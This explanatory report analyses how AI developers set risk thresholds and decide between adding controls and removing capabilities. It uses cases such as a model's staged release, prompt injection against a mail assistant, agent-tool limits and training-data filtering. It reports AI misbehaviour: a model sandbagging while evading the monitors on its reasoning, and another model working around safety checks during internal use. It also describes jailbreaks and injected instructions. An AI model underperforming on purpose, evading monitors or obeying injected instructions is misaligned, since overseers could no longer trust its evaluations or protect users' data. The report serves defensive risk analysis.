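| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability levels guide the safeguards, with no general promise to stop | Anthropic, with external review in some cases | An overall assessment in Risk Reports |
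| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Levels | Internal governance | An explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

In all three cases, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

### The EU code and paired indicators

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) combines thresholds with a decision about whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The four main risks the chapter covers are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

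A developer that signs the chapter defines risk tiers for its models, mainly by capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty about the model and its mitigations. If a tier starts at a test score of 60%, for example, the developer might treat any model scoring above 50% as having reached it. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add mitigations, restrict the model or withdraw it.

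The developer still makes this decision, but it has to report its reasons to the EU's AI Office. The report must also describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For a model whose safety depends on refusals, one such condition might be that someone discovers a jailbreak that works on nearly every harmful request.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, starts with the amount of risk a developer will tolerate and then sets thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measures the source of danger, and a key control indicator measures the safeguards. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold that keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

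The mail assistant's company could do this with the numbers it already has. Its risk indicator might be the number of hostile messages a year, and its control indicator the share of otherwise successful attacks that its filter misses. If the company can tolerate a loss of $10,000 a year, the pairs are:

| Hostile messages a year | Expected loss without the filter | Most the filter may miss |
|---|---|---|
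| 100 | $200,000 | 5% |
| 200 | $400,000 | 2.5% |
| 400 | $800,000 | 1.25% |

When hostile mail doubles, the company knows that the filter's miss rate must halve, from 5% to 2.5%, to keep the expected number of missed messages the same. It also needs more evidence, because showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2.5% takes 119 trials without a miss, compared with 59 for 5%.

Developers' capability thresholds are usually more specific than their standards for safeguards. Paired indicators would correct this imbalance, but the two numbers in a pair are hard to connect. The company can calculate its loss from messages and success rates, whereas nobody has comparable data on how a model's hacking score changes the chance of a disaster. A developer could still set a pair by judgement, for example by requiring safeguards to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack if the model exceeds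 a certain hacking score. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had met the standard, but not whether the standard was high enough.

### GPT-6 Astra, from finding to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has designated as Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

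On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out this level of capability. Without waiting for a firmer finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that lacked the stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and started monitoring it whenever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how demanding safeguards can be. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. But the company had to train Astra before it could discover the model's capabilities, so some of the development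 the rule was meant to protect had already happened.

OpenAI believed the model met the threshold by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence. In one test, Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

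Irregular, which had supplied Anthropic's test environments, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used this result to argue that Astra fell short of "many" hardened systems, but it chose the more cautious reading.

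The safeguards needed separate evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to obtain forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Four outside security firms then tested Astra with its other safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself, however, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added mitigations.

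Another safeguard monitors for Astra acting beyond its instructions and can pause or end a conversation. It runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the model.

OpenAI put the full case in an internal safeguards report. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public summary omits details that could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it makes the decision about safeguards harder for outsiders to check than the capability finding.

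The organisation behind the decision was also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the model's most advanced cyber capabilities restricted and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

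Astra is still rated Critical with all its safeguards on. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to argue that the safeguards made it a medium-risk model. The current method more accurately reflects the risk if the safeguards fail.

### Gradual risk and fixed steps

Risk usually increases gradually, but a threshold changes the required safeguards all at once. Suppose a threshold is at a test score of 60%, each point adds $1 million a year to the expected harm, and the required safeguards prevent 90% of that harm. A model that scores 59% needs no extra safeguards, so its expected harm is $59 million a year. A model that scores 61% requires the safeguards, which reduce its expected harm to $6.1 million a year, about a tenth of the less capable model's.

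The test may not show whether a model is above or below the threshold. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The thresholds can be rough. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical biological capability, a model predicts which variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI based on expert guidance. OpenAI uses such numbers as indications alongside other evidence. This reduces the harm from an arbitrary threshold, but it also makes the threshold a less automatic trigger.

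OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, as High in cybersecurity and gave it the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Weaker protection may be reasonable for a less capable model, but the labels don't show how much less capable Sol is.

Developers' main response is to apply stronger safeguards before a model clearly crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI did this when it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. Google DeepMind's early mitigations and the EU's safety margins also protect against uncertainty in the capability score. These measures still leave a jump in required safeguards, but at a lower level of capability.

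Steps also have a practical advantage over a continuous score, because engineers can prepare specific safeguards for each threshold and employees can object if the company releases a model without them. With a continuous score, a company could keep accepting small increases without ever reaching a point where it had to stop.

### Evaluations that miss capabilities

A threshold works only if the developer notices that a model has reached it, and refusals can hide what a model is able to do. In a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and incomplete safe answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true score is probably between the two and could be above or below the baseline.

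Developers can reduce the risk that refusals hide a model's capabilities by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no training to refuse. OpenAI used one for several of its Critical biology tests. Its scores weren't consistently higher, which suggests that refusals weren't hiding much capability in those tests.

Testers can also stop too early. Astra needed 41 hours in total to break into the official version of the browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. A tester who allowed one day would have recorded a failed attack. Attackers may have more time than testers, and better tools may appear after release.

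A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. This makes it less certain that monitoring would have revealed deliberate underperformance in Astra's real evaluations, though it doesn't show that any occurred.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI suspects that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also did well on this test, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

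### One model with different access

A capability level describes only the model, but risk also depends on who can use the model and what it can reach. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a working demonstration of an exploit with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals. The model is Critical in both cases, but a stolen Daybreak Blue account would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

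Developers can answer that their safeguards already take access into account. OpenAI requires stronger account security for individual Daybreak Blue users and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests even with Daybreak Blue. Readers can find such differences in a safeguards report, but the "Critical" rating does not reflect them.

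The "Critical" label can be even more misleading for a company that builds its own system on the model. In OpenAI's tests, hidden instructions succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on the mail assistant succeed 5% of the time. If switching from Sol to Astra reduced that rate in the same proportion, the expected loss would fall from $200,000 to about $11,000 a year. The assistant's results could be different, and a successful attacker might do more with the stronger model. But a company that treated "Critical" as a rating of its own deployment might reject the model that would reduce its losses the most.

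## When removing capability beats adding controls

With a model that better resists hidden instructions, the mail assistant could still open the same files. The company could remove that access instead, but it would lose whatever the assistant does with the files.

### The break-even rule

Let L be the expected annual loss before any new measure. A control removes a share c of that loss and costs K a year. A capability cut takes away something the system can do or reach. It removes a share r of the loss and costs U a year in lost usefulness. With the control, the company bears (1 − c)L + K in total. With the cut, it bears (1 − r)L + U. The cut is therefore cheaper when:

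(r − c)L > U − K

For the mail assistant, L is $200,000. The filter halves the loss, so c is 0.5, and suppose it costs $20,000 a year. Removing access to company files cuts the loss by 90%, so r is 0.9. The left side comes to $80,000, and removing access is the better choice if the lost usefulness is worth less than $100,000 a year.

The company can estimate U from staff time. Suppose whenever the assistant can't search the files, an employee spends 15 minutes finding the answer, at $40 an hour. If half of the 10,000 messages need a search, U is $50,000. If all of them do, U is $100,000, which is the break-even point.

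A deployer can remove only part of a capability. Suppose the payroll folder accounts for 60% of the expected loss and the assistant never needs it. Closing that folder reduces the expected loss from $200,000 to $80,000 without making the assistant less useful, and the filter then halves the remaining loss to $40,000.

| Option | Expected loss | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
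| Filter | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| No file access | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Payroll folder closed, plus filter | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Removing all file access easily beats the filter, but closing one folder and buying the filter is better than either. A company that compared only the two extremes would needlessly give up $50,000 of useful work. Buying the filter after removing all file access would also waste money, because the filter would then save $10,000 a year and cost $20,000.

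### Uncertainty, persistence and very large losses

The rule uses averages, so uncertainty about a control doesn't change the answer by itself. If the filter is equally likely to remove 20% or 80% of the loss, c still averages 0.5. But estimates of c tend to be too high. A filter that stops 90% of the attacks it scans may stop only 68% of all attacks once the company counts attachments and outages. Using 68% instead of 90% raises the cost below which removing file access is the better choice from $20,000 to about $63,000 a year.

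The company can also get r wrong, for instance if there are copies of the files in a second folder that nobody listed. That mistake is easier to find than an overestimate of c, because an administrator can check the assistant's access directly.

Persistent attackers weaken the case for the filter further. If a thief who wants only the payroll file sends 100 messages to get it, the filter only lowers the chance of at least one success from 99.4% to 92%, the same as for a year of ordinary hostile mail. Closing the folder lowers that chance to zero, however many messages the thief sends.

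Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that such a thief appears, and that losing the payroll file this way would cost $5 million. This adds about $50,000 to the expected annual loss, and the filter removes less than $4,000 of that. If removing file access would stop the thief completely, the break-even cost of removing it rises from $100,000 to about $146,000. The case for removal is stronger still if a $5 million loss would bankrupt the company, since it couldn't average that loss over a hundred years.

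The answer also depends on whose losses count. The $200,000 leaves out $675,000 a year that customers lose and never recover. If the company counts these losses, and both measures reduce them in the same proportions as its own, removing file access is worthwhile at any cost below $370,000.

### Why safety engineers eliminate hazards first

Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard before they guard against it. The usual ranking for workplaces, called the hierarchy of controls, puts elimination first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, physical guards, rules and training, and finally protective equipment. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the reasoning as "what you don't have, can't leak". A plant that stores no toxic gas doesn't rely on a valve holding or a worker remembering a procedure.

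For the mail assistant, elimination means removing file access. Substitution might mean giving it a folder of approved answers instead. The mail filter is a guard, and telling staff to check the assistant's replies is a rule.

The ranking reflects how measures fail, so it is most useful when c is hard to estimate. It leaves out U, and elimination can move a hazard elsewhere. For example, a plant that keeps less of a chemical on site may need more deliveries by road. If the assistant can't search the contracts, staff may start emailing them to each other, and the company should count that risk too.

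### Meta's Rule of Two

The mail assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so removing any one would block the theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical email agent. An agent with all three of the rule's properties in one session needs supervision until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

| Property removed | Meta's design for an email agent | What the company's assistant would lose |
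|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders | Most of its job, which is to answer outsiders |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It has no access to either | Answers that depend on company files |
| External communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The ability to answer strangers without staff time |

Human checking might be the cheapest of these for the company. At two minutes per reply, 10,000 checks would cost about $13,000 a year. To beat the $70,000 total for removing file access, the staff would have to catch at least 72% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. They might manage that at first but not months later. The company would need to test the check, because it is a control and doesn't remove a capability, and Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

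Meta expects that a hijacked agent will do no meaningful harm if it has no access to sensitive data or systems. That seems optimistic for an assistant with a genuine company email address, which could still send customers a false payment request. Meta does say the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or the less serious effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a reply.

The rule applies to a session, so an agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. In one of Meta's examples, an agent browses the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This keeps the agent more useful than removing the capability from the start would, but the order matters because an agent that read internal files first could send their contents out over the web.

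Meta's argument rests on how the attack works, and it reports no measured success rates or loss of usefulness.

### Product modes that switch features off

Developers can also let users choose to remove capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts the ways an injected instruction could send data out. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

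With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. If no live request leaves OpenAI's network, an attacker can't receive stolen data hidden in a web address. The mode also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, which carry out long tasks, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. OpenAI recommends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. The break-even rule supports this advice. An executive with confidential merger plans has a high L and may lose little by reading only stored pages, while a researcher who needs today's news has a high U. Making the mode optional lets each of them choose, although many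 users won't know their own L.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists several gaps in the protection. Hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. The mode doesn't restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so data may still leak through a risky app that an administrator leaves on. Users with personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat. A rater should therefore lower the exposure score only for the apps and chats the mode restricts.

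OpenAI labels other risky features "Elevated Risk" and leaves them available. The label does not remove any capability, so its value depends on what users do after reading it.

### RATION and limits for each task

Permanently removing a tool makes it unavailable even for tasks that need it. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity that sets limits for one task at a time.

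Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as the one address the agent may write to or the most it may spend. It also assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for normal activity, both based on harmless past runs. The thresholds cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact third parties, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs.

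An ordinary program then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. Counting activity catches attacks whose steps are individually allowed, such as repeatedly restarting a service until nobody can use it.

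RATION is a control under the counting rule used earlier, because the agent's tools stay connected and a separate program has to stop their misuse. Du and colleagues compared it with 13 other defences. One of them, Tool Filter, is closer to a capability cut, because it chooses a fixed set of tools based on the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on four sets of tests and how many tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

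| Test set | Attack success, no defence | Tool Filter | RATION | Tasks completed, no defence | Tool Filter | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 29.0% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 56.8% | 80.0% |

On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent also failed every task, so switching the agent off would have had the same result.

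Tool Filter stopped more attacks than RATION on DTap, but on the figures below it is never the best choice, whatever the size of the loss. Suppose the undefended agent does work worth V a year and loses L a year to attacks, every task is worth the same and every successful attack costs the same. Tool Filter removes 71% of the loss and 64% of the work, while RATION removes 57% of the loss and less than 1% of the work. By the break-even rule, Tool Filter is better than RATION only if L is more than about 4.6 times V. But once L exceeds about 2.3 times V, the losses outweigh the agent's work even with RATION, and the owner should switch the agent off.

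The results depend on the model. Du and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for every test set except DTap. When they ran the newer GPT-5.4 without defences, the AgentDyn attacks never succeeded, so removing capability would have reduced usefulness without preventing any attacks on that test. But attacks succeeded against the same undefended model 53.3% of the time on DTap's travel tasks.

How well a control works also depends on the attacker. On DTap's telecoms tasks, attacks against RATION succeeded 6.4% of the time, but up to 15.7% of the time after researchers used automated methods to tailor the attacks to RATION. The successful attacks mostly exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

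RATION would probably help the mail assistant less than these tests suggest. It assumes that a trusted user starts each task, and on AgentDyn most of the reduction in attack success came from limits taken from the user's request, which lowered it from 53.7% to 9.1%. The mail assistant's tasks start with a message from an outsider. Allowing the assistant to reply only to the sender wouldn't stop a thief who asks for the payroll file. The company would have to write its own limits, such as a ban on attaching any file from outside the product folder.

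### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. In 2025 this looked like durable protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their filter first looked for suspicious keywords. In one version, a second model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of those in the main training stage.

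The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-answer questions about the removed topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of relevant science. Earlier safeguards had consistently been undone in several hundred steps or fewer.

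A filtered model could still do well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as could happen if the model had web search. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes harmful text blocked this. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a passage containing the answer.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in the 2025 study would cost about $50 today, though the attacker would also need suitable data and some skill. Resistance to ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is high compared with earlier safeguards, but a serious attacker could easily afford $50.

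In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes to learn patterns in proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Biologists use such models to predict things such as the effects of mutations. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models gained only 36% as much on that task, but 99% as much on proteins from other organisms. Filtering therefore became more effective in larger models, with little loss for other uses.

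However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. The filter also did most of its damage to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none to predictions about the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would mislead readers about which viruses the filter covered.

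In the break-even rule, r depends on the attacker. It may be high for a novice who uses the model without modifying it, and close to zero for a biologist with $80 and the right data. Filtering protects a closed model better, because the developer can stop outsiders from retraining it.

The developer can also reverse the cut if its drawbacks are too great. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that a developer could train dual-use material back in fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch, although this would still be quite expensive for an adversary. Maiwald and colleagues' figures suggest that it isn't always expensive.

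### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, amid growing concern about AI-powered attacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company removed material related to cyberattacks from training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

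The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. New training would have raised that score by 57 points, and the cut reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points, so the trimmed model was still a far more capable hacking tool than K3.

One likely reason is that the cut came late. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. K3 was already strong. In a NIST test, it outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June. Removing material from later training would not erase what the base had learned. Writing an exploit also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Biological facts are probably easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than hacking is from coding.

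Moonshot said it wanted to avoid raising the limit of what freely available models can do. The cut met that aim, since by Moonshot's own count DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%. But the cut can't have reduced the danger from attackers much, because those who want the extra few points can download the DeepSeek model.

### Restricted release

A developer can also leave the capability in the model and limit who can use it. OpenAI, for example, reserves most of GPT-6 Astra's exploit-writing for vetted security professionals. Unlike a filter, this keeps most of the model's value for defenders, and the developer can withdraw access later, which isn't possible with open weights. The remaining risk comes from stolen accounts and vetted users who misuse the model.

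Two methods from the research on filtering could support a restricted release. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a closed model's training data, then let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users.

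The most restrictive option is not to release a model at all. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its own experience supports this. Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks during internal use, and the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems did so during tests. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but the model can still act badly, and it may have more access inside the developer's network than any customer would give it. An internal model therefore needs its own rating, with a list of what it can reach.

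### The case for keeping capability

Adversa AI takes the opposite view for powerful agents with weak defences, the largest group in its survey. It sees adding controls as the only solution, because reducing the attack surface would mean removing the capability that makes the agent valuable. The AIRQ score follows the same principle.

This is right about some capabilities. A coding agent that can't run code is a much worse product, as Tool Filter's results show. But it implies that everything an agent can reach is useful, and the payroll folder is an obvious counterexample. Adversa AI's own advice is also less one-sided than its verdict. It recommends watching outgoing traffic and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, which often means removing a capability. Adversa AI says these two measures together break most attack chains.

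A stronger objection is that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. A security team uses exploit-writing skill to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix, and a vaccine researcher may want to know how a virus will mutate. The harm they would have prevented belongs in U. Suppose removing a skill from a model would prevent $9 million of attacks a year but stop defenders from preventing $10 million of others. Removing it would do more harm than good, even before counting lost sales. These figures are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones, which is an argument for restricting access to a skill before deleting it.

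Users may also move to less protected tools. If the company removes the mail assistant's file access, some employees may paste contracts into personal chatbot accounts. Suppose this creates $60,000 a year of new expected loss. The cut then leaves $80,000 of loss instead of $20,000, so r falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the break-even cost falls from $100,000 to $40,000. With U at $50,000, the filter alone would be the better choice. Controls can also push users to other tools, especially when approval steps interrupt them often, so the company should look for this effect whichever option it chooses.

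Adversa AI advises starting new deployments with a narrow agent, proving the controls in production and then expanding, because adding access later is easier than taking it away. The company deploying the mail assistant could launch it with only the product folder and log every message it has to pass to staff because it lacks a file. After a few months, the company could see from the log which folders the assistant needs and how much staff time each would save. It could then compare each folder's measured U with the loss that folder would add.
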